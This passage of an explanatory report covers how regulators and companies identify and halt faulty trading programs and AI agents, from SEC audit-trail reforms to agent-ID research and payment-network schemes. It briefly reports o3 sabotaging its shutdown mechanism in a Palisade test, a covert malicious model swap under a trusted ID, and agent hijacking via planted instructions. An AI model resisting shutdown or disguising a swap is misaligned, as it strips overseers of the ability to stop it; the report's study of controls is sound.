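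The case for asking brokers for investors' names is still fairly strong. A thief who broke into the CAT would no longer find every investor's name in one place, and a regulator who wanted to watch a particular person would first have to ask that person's broker. The SEC took the risk of misuse by regulators seriously enough to ask the public how to prevent staff from using the CAT to target people out of personal or political hostility.

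A better request system could keep these advantages and shorten the wait. The Forum and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents large brokers and banks, have each proposed one. In SIFMA's version, a regulator would enter an account code and a date, and the broker would return the customer's details, encrypted. The SEC has asked whether such a system should also supply LEIs, which would identify the company behind an account.

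### Who pays for the CAT and who controls it

The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT and make decisions through a committee on which each has one vote. But many exchanges belong to the same few companies, and FINRA complained in October 2025 that four groups held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers pay a large part of the bill but have no vote. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) adds that the SEC has no vote either and thinks this structure has made disputes over costs and priorities hard to settle.

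The CAT's first serious setback in court was over its funding. In September 2023 the SEC approved a formula for dividing the costs between the exchanges and brokers. On 25 July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's order in a case brought by the American Securities Association, and sent the matter back to the SEC. The CAT kept running because the exchanges paid for it from reserves they had already collected.

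In March 2026 the SEC approved a new formula based on the number of shares traded. The exchanges and FINRA pay one third, brokers for buyers pay another third, and brokers for sellers pay the rest. Opponents challenged it in the same court eight days later. The formula is temporary in any case, because the CAT cannot bill brokers after 31 March 2028.

By then the SEC was reviewing the whole system. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, had said that the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC asked more than 90 questions, including whether to abolish the CAT. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA urged the SEC to pay for the system from its own budget and get rid of the exchanges' plan. In August, Atkins announced that the SEC would rescind Rule 613 (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*).

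On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed replacing Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or to an organisation it chooses. Congress would fund the CAT through the SEC's annual budget. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the public has until 25 January 2027 to comment and that the SEC has set no date for a final rule.

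The proposal has unusually broad support. SIFMA backs it, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), and Randall reports that the American Securities Association welcomed it. FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel had told the SEC earlier in the year that Congress should fund the system.

Investors would probably still pay, because the SEC by law recovers its annual budget through fees on the exchanges, which charge their members, who charge their customers. The larger change would be that the SEC had a reason to economise, since it would have to ask Congress for money to fund costly features that it can now require others to pay for.

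### What a live version would need

The CAT cannot stop an order. It receives reports after the event and is not connected to exchanges' kill switches or brokers' controls. Using it to guide a halt while the trading was still going on would require several expensive changes.

Most obviously, firms would have to report events as they happened. If the 154 trillion events of 2024 had all fallen within regular trading hours, FINRA CAT would have received about 26 million a second on average, and far more at busy moments. Leaving out options market makers' quotes would reduce the load considerably, but it would also hide a market maker whose quoting program had malfunctioned.

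FINRA CAT would also have to link the reports within seconds, before firms had corrected them. Firms now have until Thursday to correct Monday's mistakes. A wrong link that would waste some time in an investigation could halt the wrong customer in a live system. The operator would probably have to treat early links as grounds for slowing an account down or calling a broker, and fully block the account only after somebody had checked the link.

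Inaccurate clocks would limit what even perfect reports could show. The November proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1. If one firm's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, their timestamps for the same moment can differ by 100 milliseconds. The chain still gives the right sequence for a single order, since an exchange cannot receive an order before the broker sends it. But it doesn't show which of two unrelated traders' orders came first, so a program that reacted to a price fall within a millisecond could appear to have caused it.

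Stopping a single program would also require a program number in the reports, like the one Eurex members attach to their orders. Without it, the narrowest target in the CAT is an account. Someone would also need a fast way to send a halt to the brokers and exchanges that can carry it out.

The SEC has been moving in the opposite direction. It gave up next-day linking to save money, and the November proposal would leave the reported data much as they are. But a CAT without live orders may still provide much of the benefit of a live one.

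Suppose Cole's program goes wrong and floods Exchange A with orders. The exchange can see that the orders come from North, so its staff call North with an order number. North finds account F7 in its own records and blocks it. None of this requires the CAT. But the program is still connected to South, and neither North nor Exchange A knows that.

The CAT does hold that link, because F7 and F2 share the CCID K42. Unlike orders, the link changes only when a customer opens or closes an account, so a list from the night before would nearly always be good enough. Brokers have no access to CCIDs, so once North had blocked F7, a regulator would have to look up K42 and ask South to block or slow F2. It could do both within minutes if it had prepared the list and had a contact on duty at each broker.

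Nobody would need Cole's name for this, because each broker recognises its own account codes. Removing names from the CAT therefore makes it harder to punish a trader but only slightly harder to halt the trading. The block would still be broader than necessary, because it would also stop Cole's other programs at both brokers and any orders Cole placed by hand.

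## From 2024: research proposals for AI agent identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each agent instance, meaning a single running copy of a program. None of the identifiers that trading firms use is that specific. An LEI identifies a company, the CAT's customer ID identifies whoever owns a set of accounts, and a German algorithm number is the same on every server that runs the algorithm.

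For example, two people's chat sessions with ChatGPT are separate instances. They can behave very differently if one user has given unusual instructions, an attacker has hijacked a session, or something has gone wrong.

### What an agent ID would contain

The proposed ID has an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier joins a code for the system to a code for the instance. If the hotel chain's disinfectant agent were instance 417 of a system called M1, its identifier would be M1:417. The attributes are facts that somebody dealing with the agent might want to know, and Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest these:

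- a system card, which describes the system and how it performed in tests;
- a database of past incidents involving the system;
- the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it has created.

The links between instances matter most for stopping an agent, because a faulty agent may have passed its work to others. An outdated system card is quite likely but does less harm. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original card.

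The company that hosts the system, such as OpenAI or Microsoft, would issue the ID and send it with each request the agent makes to another service. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that gathers recommendations from many websites, malfunctions, and starts spamming forums and overloading services. The agent's access keys differ from one service to the next, but every service would report the same ID to the host. The host could then see that the complaints concern one agent and shut it down.

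In their 2025 follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues say one purpose of an ID is to allow action against a particular agent. They expect agent IDs to allow interventions similar to those of an operating system, which can use a process number to limit one program's resources without disturbing the rest.

The comparison slightly overstates how much an identifier would help in stopping an agent. An operating system both assigns process numbers and controls the processor, so it can find and stop any process. On the internet, different companies have these powers, and a host that receives a complaint may not respond.

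### Tying the ID to the right agent

Chan and colleagues considered three ways an attacker might abuse an ID: altering it on its way to the recipient, forging one in the host's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and the host's digital signature exposes a forgery. To prevent the third abuse, the host would also have to tie the ID to whatever the agent sends. One possible model is C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements about origin to images and other content. In the marketplace, the host might sign a statement that a particular order came from M1:417. If another agent copied the statement onto its own order, the signature would not match that order.

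A valid signature gives little assurance if the signer is careless, a problem the 2024 proposal does not address. Website privacy seals had a similar problem. Chan and colleagues recounted in 2025 that the company TRUSTe often awarded its seal without making the checks it claimed to make, and that a 2009 study found sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

Theft is a harder problem. A thief who obtains the secret key behind an ID can make one agent look like somebody else's. Revoking the ID would stop the thief's agent wherever services check it, but it would also cut off the rightful owner, who might then face accusations without the expertise to answer them. Chan and colleagues reply that everyone who relies on an ID should be able to see that a thief has compromised it, and that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. This is sensible for an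 investigation, but a marketplace receiving €1,000 of bad orders every second has to act on the ID first and sort out the owner's complaint afterwards.

The scheme also depends on the agent having a host. Someone who runs an open model on a computer at home has no company to issue an ID, and many small developers are in the same position. If services demanded IDs, these people would have to move to a commercial host or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that supplies websites with the certificates they need for encrypted connections. That would probably keep the cost low, but the issuer would know very little about the person behind an agent. Services could use its IDs to block the agent, but the IDs would be little help in finding the owner, who could easily request another.

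### A chain of signatures from the user to the agent

The marketplace can use an instance ID to identify which agent placed an order, but not to check whether anybody authorised the agent to buy. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a chain of signed tokens that would show both. Their proposal builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a widely used login protocol in which one company, the OpenID provider, confirms a user's identity to other websites.

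For the hotel chain, the chain of tokens would work like this:

1. The head of purchasing logs in to the provider, which issues a signed ID token for that person.
2. The head of purchasing registers the disinfectant agent with the provider. The agent gets its own agent-ID token, which contains a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what the agent can and cannot do.
3. The head of purchasing signs a delegation token, which authorises the agent to buy supplies. It includes a hash of each of the other two tokens, a short digest that changes if anyone alters the original. Nobody can therefore substitute another agent or another user.
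4. The agent presents the tokens to the marketplace, which checks the signatures and can ask the provider whether the user and the agent are genuine.

| Token | What the marketplace learns from it | What stops if the marketplace refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The provider has authenticated this person | Every agent that relies on this person's login |
| Agent-ID token | Which agent this is, and what its registration says about it | This agent, and any copy that uses the same token |
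| Delegation token | This person authorised this agent, for what purpose and until when | This agent's work for this person |

The delegation token is the best one to revoke, because the marketplace can then refuse the agent while the head of purchasing keeps working. South and colleagues also suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and personal tasks, so that a fault in one doesn't have to shut down the other.

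An agent with valid tokens can still misbehave, but the delegation can include limits. If the head of purchasing had set a daily limit of €5,000 and the marketplace had enforced it, the agent would have had to stop after ten orders, or five seconds, before anyone had diagnosed the fault.

South and colleagues would rather limit the money, files or tools an agent may use than describe its task in general terms. Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit, but a language model has to interpret an instruction such as "buy what the hotel needs" and may get it wrong. South and colleagues would let a model translate the user's instructions into exact rules, which the user would check before they took effect. They leave the accuracy of this translation to later work.

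### What counts as one agent

AI agents can copy themselves, create helpers and change the model they run on, so a halt order that names one agent may be ambiguous. Eurex faced a simpler version of this problem when it had to decide which changes turn a trading program into a new algorithm. Chan and colleagues suggested the following rules for instances:

- An instance that a user saves and later reloads keeps its ID.
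- A copy that starts from another instance's history gets a new ID, with a link to the original.
- Two instances that combine produce a third, with links to both.
- A change of underlying model changes the system half of the identifier.

The reasoning is that two copies share a past but then act independently. The link matters because the original's record is still useful for judging the copy. However, users can avoid the link fairly easily by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

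In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) approach the question through legal liability. They imagine an assistant that copies itself 17 times to speed up somebody's home internet and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these AI agents had connected to a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many separate ones there were.

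Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity links each action to a human principal who can answer for it. Thick identity sorts the agents into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. They think thin identity is not enough, because people can't supervise everything their agents do, and that the law will also have to penalise agents directly, for instance by taking away money the agents control.

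Such penalties have to fall on the right unit. Arbel and colleagues compare the agents to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna for Betty's acts will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. Similarly, when two copies of an agent are pursuing the same harmful goal, stopping one leaves the other able to achieve it.

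### The algorithmic corporation

The proposed remedy is a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold the master key and issue other agents tokens with narrower powers, such as approving purchases of up to $100. A public registry would record the owner, the public keys and the limits on each agent's authority, and a marketplace could check an order against the registry in a fraction of a second. Whatever an agent did with a valid token would legally be the A-corp's act, which would provide thin identity.

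Thick identity should then emerge from self-interest. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so a manager would share important keys only with agents whose goals matched its own. A-corps that shared keys with the wrong agents would waste their resources and disappear.

This might describe what happens in the long run, but an A-corp could do a lot of damage before going bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues would also, by default, limit the owners' liability to what they had invested, with exceptions such as fraud. The theory is of little use to somebody who has to stop an agent immediately, but the tokens would help, because the manager could revoke one and leave the A-corp's other agents working.

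### One halt order, six possible meanings

Suppose the disinfectant agent, M1:417, misreads the stock field at 9:00. At 9:01 it copies itself to buy faster. At 9:02 the original creates three sub-agents, one to order more disinfectant and two to compare delivery times. At 9:03 the hotel chain's software moves the original to a newer system, M2, and at 9:04 the marketplace orders a halt.

The chain now has 29 agents. Three of them (the original, its copy and one sub-agent) are buying disinfectant, and the other 26 are doing nothing wrong. Suppose also that the chain's five original cleaning-supply agents, and any agents they create, belong to one A-corp. Arbel and colleagues write about liability and do not say what a halt order should cover, but each of their definitions implies an answer.

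| What the halt order names | Agents it covers | Faulty agents stopped | Innocent agents caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact identifier M1:417 | None, because the original now runs on M2 | 0 | 0 |
| Instance 417 on any system, if the host has kept that number | The original | 1 | 0 |
| Instance 417 and all its descendants | The original, the copy and three sub-agents | 3 | 2 |
| The accountable principal (thin identity) | All the hotel chain's agents | 3 | 26 |
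| Agents that share the goal of buying disinfectant (thick identity) | The original, the copy and one sub-agent | 3 | 0 |
| The A-corp | The five cleaning-supply agents, the copy and three sub-agents | 3 | 6 |

Thick identity gives the best result in theory, but the marketplace has no reliable way to apply it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Which agents count as one unit also depends on how the goal is described. If the shared goal is keeping the hotel clean, the two sub-agents that compare delivery times belong to the same unit as the buyers. If each copy wants to be the one that completes the purchase, even the original and its copy may count as two agents.

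Following the links from instance 417 is more practical. It catches two innocent agents, but it requires only a record of which agent created which, not a judgment about the agents' goals. The record may be incomplete if a sub-agent runs with a different host. Chan and colleagues give an example in which an agent makes scam calls through sub-agents at several hosts, and each sub-agent carries a link to its creator. They say only that IDs could save investigators time in this case, since the police might find the culprit through internet addresses anyway.

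What an agent counts as itself may affect whether it resists being stopped. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when it was told to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Such resistance is a further reason to revoke an agent's credential or cut its connection from outside.

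### When the model changes but the ID does not

A change of model can defeat a halt by accident, as it did at 9:03 in the example, or deliberately. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earns a good reputation and then secretly switches to a malicious model while keeping its valid ID. Neither blocking M1 nor checking the agent's key would catch this agent.

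Ramil and colleagues propose tying an agent's ID to a digital fingerprint of its model, a record of how the agent behaves over time, a key that proves control of the ID, and a signed delegation from a human. An earlier scheme by Huang and colleagues also records the model's fingerprint, but relies on outside issuers to vouch for it. Ramil and colleagues argue that an attacker who compromised an issuer could get it to approve a swapped model. Their behavioural check does not depend on the issuer, but it can detect a swap only once the agent acts out of character, which may be after the new model has started to do harm.

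### Surveillance, and IDs that conceal the user's name

An ID that works across services helps them stop a faulty agent together, but it also helps them watch the agent's user. M1:417 doesn't reveal a name, but a personal assistant that shows the same ID to a pharmacy, a bank and a political group leaves a trail much like that of browser cookies, and the times and details of its activity may be enough to identify the user. The host's list of which ID belongs to which customer could leak, or a government could demand it. Chan and colleagues also worry that services would rank users by their agents' records and unfairly turn some away.

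Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that attackers could also use leaked activity logs to learn which agents are worth attacking and which websites they visit often. An attacker could then plant hidden instructions on those sites and take control of an agent when it reads them.

The usual response to privacy concerns is to give agents pseudonymous IDs and disclose the user's name only for good cause. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the shop checks that the card is valid and the bank keeps the customer's name private unless legal process compels disclosure. Pseudonymous IDs work well for stopping an agent because nobody needs the user's name to block it, as with Dana Cole's trading accounts.

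A pseudonym hides a name, but activity under it can still be traced. As one answer, South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, signed statements from which a user or agent can disclose only the parts a service needs, without always going through one central provider. But they note that established login protocols have well-tested ways to revoke a token, and that verifiable credentials need more work to match them at scale. Agents that use the more private design may therefore be harder to stop.

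An agent could also use a different number at every service. That would prevent its activity from being linked across services, but a second marketplace could not recognize the agent from a warning about number 417. A compromise could follow the CAT, where each broker uses its own account codes and only regulators can see which codes belong to the same customer. An intermediary could keep a similar list for agents, but users would have to trust it a great deal, since a thief or an overreaching government would want that list.

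### Requiring IDs only for risky actions

The other main reply to the privacy objections is to ask for IDs less often. Chan and colleagues would ask for them mainly at services through which agents make large payments or contact people. Arbel and colleagues describe a lighter version of their scheme for areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. An agent that only looks up train times would not need an ID. This would spare most users and small developers the burden.

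The disinfectant orders might never have reached a threshold for large single payments, because each was worth only €500, although together they added up to €60,000 a minute. A threshold based on running totals would have worked, provided the marketplace could tell that the orders came from the same agent or account.

In 2024 Chan and colleagues also recommended that services slow down agents without IDs instead of excluding them. This seems a reasonable default, because a small developer's agent without an ID could still buy things, and a faulty one could do only limited damage before somebody noticed.

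Their 2025 paper adds a cruder fallback that works without individual IDs. A website could give agents a separate entrance, or "agent channel", and close it in an emergency while people kept using the ordinary site. Closing the channel would also stop every well-behaved agent, and would miss any agent that used the human entrance. In a marketplace where all the customers are agents, it would halt the whole market.

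### What researchers have built and tested

Most of this work is still at the design stage. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments but does not report any. South and colleagues build on login protocols that already work across the internet, but the record of those protocols is little evidence of how well the new delegation tokens would control AI agents.

Arbel and colleagues say that the registry for their proposed A-corps does not exist yet, although it would use familiar technology. They have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation is relevant to whether penalties can influence AI agents, but it does not address whether anyone can tell the agents apart.

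Ramil and colleagues offer mathematical proofs that their framework can detect tampering, resist impersonation and enforce time limits on an agent's authority. The proofs depend on assumptions about the cryptography and surrounding systems, so they can't show how often a behavioural check would raise a false alarm in a busy marketplace.

In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this research, including the Chan and South proposals. It found that it was too early to say whether such schemes would be effective or practical at scale, and listed cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering among the problems to be solved in real deployments. Practical evidence is more likely to come from the commercial schemes that companies began to introduce in 2025.

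## From 2025: know-your-agent checks in payments and on the web

"Know-your-agent" is modelled on banks' know-your-customer checks, but the phrase has no agreed meaning yet. In March, Tome (2026), in *Why We Need ‘Know Your Agent’ Standards Now*, called for a single standard across industries because most agents still only declared who they were, which anyone can fake. Tome's version has five parts: verifiable identities, managed credentials, minimal access rights, tamper-proof records and safeguards against hidden instructions that hijack an agent.

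Most of the checks that companies have introduced since 2025 go by other names. When a bank checks a customer, it learns the customer's name, while a shop that checks an agent often learns only which company's software sent the request. The shop can refuse that software, but it may not be able to tell one user's agent from another's.

### One purchase with a Visa card

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October 2025. According to GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), Visa and Mastercard have both processed real purchases by agents since December 2025.

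Suppose an invented shopping assistant, Larder, has 2 million users. The manager of one hotel in the chain asks it to buy ten cases of disinfectant from an online shop for at most €200, using the hotel's Visa card.

Larder's developer must get it approved before it can shop. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants that also covers Visa and American Express, lists what the networks examine. An agent must confirm who the user is, get explicit permission to buy, avoid handling real card numbers, record exactly what the user asked for and follow data privacy rules. The developer then creates a pair of keys, keeps the secret one and registers the public one in Visa's directory. The hotel doesn't register an agent of its own.

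The purchase then works roughly like this:

1. The manager logs in to Larder and authorises the purchase, perhaps with a fingerprint.
2. Larder asks Visa for a payment token, a stand-in for the card number. The token may work only once, only at this shop or only for a limited time.
3. Larder looks up the disinfectant. It signs its requests to the shop with its secret key and adds a tag, "agent-browser-auth", which marks them as browsing.
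4. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that relays the shop's traffic, fetches Larder's public key from Visa's directory and checks the signature.
5. At checkout Larder signs again, this time with the tag "agent-payer-auth", and enters the token in the ordinary card field.
6. The shop's payment processor exchanges the token with Visa for the real card details, and the hotel's bank approves or declines the payment.

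Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how Cloudflare carries out the fourth step. Cloudflare verifies the signature and confirms that it has not expired, that the tag is valid and that the request contains a one-time code Cloudflare has not seen recently. Without the code, a thief could copy a valid request and send it again.

The rules are evidently not settled yet. Mastercard tells shops in its guide to block any request whose signature is valid for more than eight minutes, but the guide's sample request has a signature that is valid for an hour.

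Each party has a different part of the record. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the signature gives the shop the time, a key identifier and a unique session identifier. If the user has consented, the shop may also receive an e-mail address, a loyalty number or a reference to the card. Visa and the bank can see the payment. Larder's developer has the manager's instructions and is probably the only party that can tell which running copy acted on them.

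Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells shops that a valid signature shows the request came from a trustworthy source. That trust is based on a review of Larder before it started shopping, which doesn't cover how the hotel's copy is behaving this morning.

### Stopping Larder, or only the hotel's purchases

Suppose the hotel's copy of Larder malfunctions and keeps ordering disinfectant. The signing key belongs to Larder as a product, so if the shop blocks the key, 2 million users can no longer use Larder at that shop. If Visa removes Larder from its registry, they can no longer use it at any shop that requires Visa's approval.

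The payment token is a much better place to intervene. If it works only once, the second order will fail unless Larder obtains another token. According to Mastercard's guide, a token can also carry a spending limit, so a €200 cap would have limited the loss before anyone noticed the fault. If Larder kept requesting new tokens, Visa or the hotel's bank could refuse them for this one card without affecting anyone else's purchases. They would need to know which card was paying, but not which copy of Larder was running.

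This works only when the harm involves a payment. An agent that overloads the shop with searches, or reserves stock in thousands of unpaid orders, may never use a token. The shop would then have to block the hotel's customer account or connection, if it can recognise either, or send the session identifier to Larder's developer and ask for help. The developer should be able to find the session if somebody is on duty to look for it.

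### Mastercard Agent Pay and agents without approval

Mastercard Agent Pay works in much the same way, with its own directory. Mastercard's guide lists a single tag for both browsing and paying, whereas Visa has a separate tag for each. A shop that wants to let agents browse but not buy can therefore use Visa's tags to distinguish the two, but would need another method for Mastercard's agents.

Mastercard says more about records. Fourez (2025) writes in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that Mastercard identifies each agent uniquely and can give the retailer the contents of the basket, the user's spending limits and the period for which the instructions are valid. PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* adds that Mastercard's tokens leave a record of which agent made each purchase. "Agent" here seems to mean a registered product such as Larder,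 since registration applies to the product.

In March 2026 Mastercard also released Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. It produces a tamper-resistant record that links the user's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. If Larder bought a thousand cases instead of ten, the record could show whether the manager or the software had made the mistake. That would help settle who pays, though the order might already have shipped by then.

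Purchases by agents weaken an existing safeguard, 3-D Secure, which shops can use to have a bank confirm that the cardholder is present, for instance through a code or a banking app. An agent usually can't complete this check, so Mastercard's guide advises shops to skip it for agents that they have verified, or to expect it to fail. The shop then relies on the agent's platform to have checked with the user. Newer versions of 3-D Secure can send the confirmation request to the cardholder's phone instead, which would also give a person the chance to notice an agent repeating the same order.

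Approval is optional for now. People who run open-source agents such as OpenClaw on their own computers have no credentials from a payment network. In its guide, Mastercard advises shops not to block these agents for that reason alone, but to apply the usual security checks for online card payments. This is reasonable, because most such agents presumably belong to ordinary shoppers, but a faulty or malicious agent can still shop without identifying itself. American Express encourages registration by covering its cardholders' losses from a registered agent's errors.

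The available adoption figures measure demand for shopping agents, not how many of those agents identify themselves. Mastercard's guide cites an April 2026 figure from Visa that nearly 47% of US shoppers use AI agents for at least one shopping activity. It also cites Adobe data showing that AI traffic to US retail sites was 4,700% higher in July 2025 than a year earlier, presumably from a very low base. Visa has forecast that agents will make millions of purchases by the 2026 holiday season. All three companies sell services to online shops, so they have a reason to emphasize growth.

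Tome reports early findings that visits from the AI browsers Comet and Atlas look like ordinary direct visits in a shop's website statistics. A shop that counts only signed requests would miss these visits.

### Web Bot Auth makes a web address the identifier

Visa and Mastercard build on Web Bot Auth, a method for signing web requests that also works without a payment network. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on it that October.

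Websites have usually recognised automated visitors by their internet addresses, which are unreliable, and by a label that each visitor chooses for itself and anyone can copy. With Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes one or more public keys on its website. The agent signs its requests and includes the web address of the keys, so a site it visits can fetch the key and check the signature.

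*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the working group's draft of 1 September (Meunier and Major, 2026), uses the web address rather than the key as the identifier. The operator can then replace its keys regularly, and sites will still recognize it. A site can slow or block all traffic signed under that address.

How narrowly a marketplace can block agents depends on how their operator publishes addresses. If the hotel chain published one address for all 25 of its agents, blocking that address would stop them all. If it published a separate address for each agent, the marketplace could block only the one buying disinfectant. A second marketplace that received a warning could also recognise the address, which it couldn't do with an access key. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and directories for agents that an operator wants to tell apart, but advise against long-lived,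 globally unique key identifiers where possible, because these make tracking easier.

ChatGPT's agent mode has one of the less specific identifiers. According to Mastercard's guide, it signs its requests under ChatGPT's own web address, and OpenAI publishes the key for checking the signatures. A site that blocks requests signed this way because of one user's agent also blocks agent mode for every other ChatGPT user. To stop only that user, the site needs other identifying information, such as a customer account.

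The draft offers a possible way around this by letting a request carry several signatures. ChatGPT's platform could sign as the host and the hotel as the customer, and a site could refuse requests with the hotel's signature. However, each customer would need to manage a key, which is realistic for a hotel chain but probably not for most people at home.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at the address signed the message. It doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another, and the draft includes no measures to prevent this. It is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

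A signature also may not cover what an agent orders. If it covers only the name of the site, which is the minimum, anyone who intercepts it can use it for other requests to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. To cover the contents of an order, the agent has to add a digest of them, which the draft leaves optional. Without the digest, the marketplace could use the signature to show that the hotel's agent had contacted it, but not that the agent had asked for a thousand cases.

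The draft does not define revocation. An operator can remove a compromised key from its website, but other sites will keep accepting the key until they refresh their copies. Sites also have no dedicated channel for warning each other about an agent, though their staff can share lists of addresses by e-mail.

Visa's and Mastercard's versions do not fully match the IETF draft, which requires every signature to carry the tag "web-bot-auth" and lets a site discard signatures with any other tag. The payment networks use their own tags, so a site that supports only the IETF version might ignore Larder's Visa signature. Mastercard's guide tells shops to look for both kinds of signature.

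### What the IETF has left out

Payment companies are interested in the IETF group, but its charter, *Web Bot Auth*, covers only websites intended mainly for people, including visits by AI agents on a user's behalf. It excludes agents' connections to interfaces built only for software, verifying the user behind an agent, rating an agent's reputation and detecting bots that don't take part.

The wholesale marketplace from the earlier example would probably fall outside this scope, because all its customers are agents. It could still adopt the same signatures, but the group isn't designing them for the marketplace's needs. An early proposal for the group, also listed as IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, describes most agent uses as "more uncertain and complex" than the urgent problem of identifying web crawlers.

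Even this limited work is behind schedule. The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operating advice in August. In September the main protocol was still a working draft, so companies that adopt it now may have to change their software later.

A related proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish a "card" for each signing agent, stating its identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. The expected rate could help in stopping an agent. If the hotel's card listed one request a minute and the agent sent two a second, the marketplace would have a reason to slow it down before anyone had worked out what was wrong. But the operator writes the card, so a dishonest operator could declare a very high rate.

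### ERC-8004 puts agents on a public register

Web Bot Auth depends on websites, and the payment schemes depend on companies that approve agents. In August 2025, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a register that no single company controls. It runs on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. The register opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

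Anyone can register an agent without asking permission. The register issues a token with a new number, and whoever owns the token controls the entry. The token points to a file that gives the agent's name and description and the addresses where other software can reach it. A second register collects customer ratings. A third is meant to hold the results of independent checks on an agent's work, but it had not opened on any of the main networks by mid-May 2026.

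Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, describes the identifier as "portable" and "censorship-resistant". These qualities appeal to people who fear being shut out by a large platform, but they make the register a poor tool for stopping agents. No issuer can revoke an entry, and if a marketplace refuses to deal with an agent under one number, the owner can register it again under another.

The owner can also sell the token. Because the ratings are tied to the agent's number, a buyer could take over a good reputation and attach a different program to it, much like the secret model swap that Ramil and colleagues warned about.

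Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three busiest networks up to 13 May 2026. Their study is the best independent evidence so far on whether agents in an open scheme identify themselves in practice.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and at least one live service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
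| With no link to a file at all | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Reviewers that appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

That leaves roughly 12,000 usable entries out of about 173,000. On Ethereum, 1% of the owners' accounts held 58.5% of the registered agents, and nearly half the agents were registered in bulk, up to 182 at a time. Ratings were no better as a warning system, because the median cost of inventing or destroying a reputation was between a quarter of a cent and about six cents, depending on the network.

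The register has continued to grow. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks on 3 August. Their figures for Ethereum and Base are lower than those of Xiong and colleagues from May, even though ledger entries are supposed to be permanent. This may be because Jin and colleagues relied on totals from a public registry service that leaves some entries out, while Xiong and colleagues read the ledgers directly. The number of registrations is a poor guide to how many working agents a marketplace could recognise.

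*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. An ERC-8004 entry can hold much of this, but the owner supplies most of it and nobody has to check it.

The payment account may be the most useful part of an ERC-8004 entry for stopping an agent. The entry can list a "wallet", the blockchain account that receives the agent's money, and changing it requires a signature from the new wallet. Agents can also pay from wallets through x402, a system for small automatic payments between programs. Jin and colleagues found that only 16,892 wallets made all 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in a 30-day period. The payments totaled about $639,000, or an average of five and a half cents each.

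A seller could refuse a wallet that showed unusual activity without knowing anything about the agent behind it. This resembles blocking Larder's payment token, but a card can be traced to a bank that knows its customer, while a wallet may not be traceable to anyone. The owner could also move the money to a new wallet and continue.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID lets a company stop its own agents

Many companies use Microsoft's Entra to control which employees and programs can log in to their systems. Entra Agent ID extends this to AI agents by giving each one its own identity. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* (a tenant is one organisation's section of Entra) explains how a company's administrators can stop agents at several levels.

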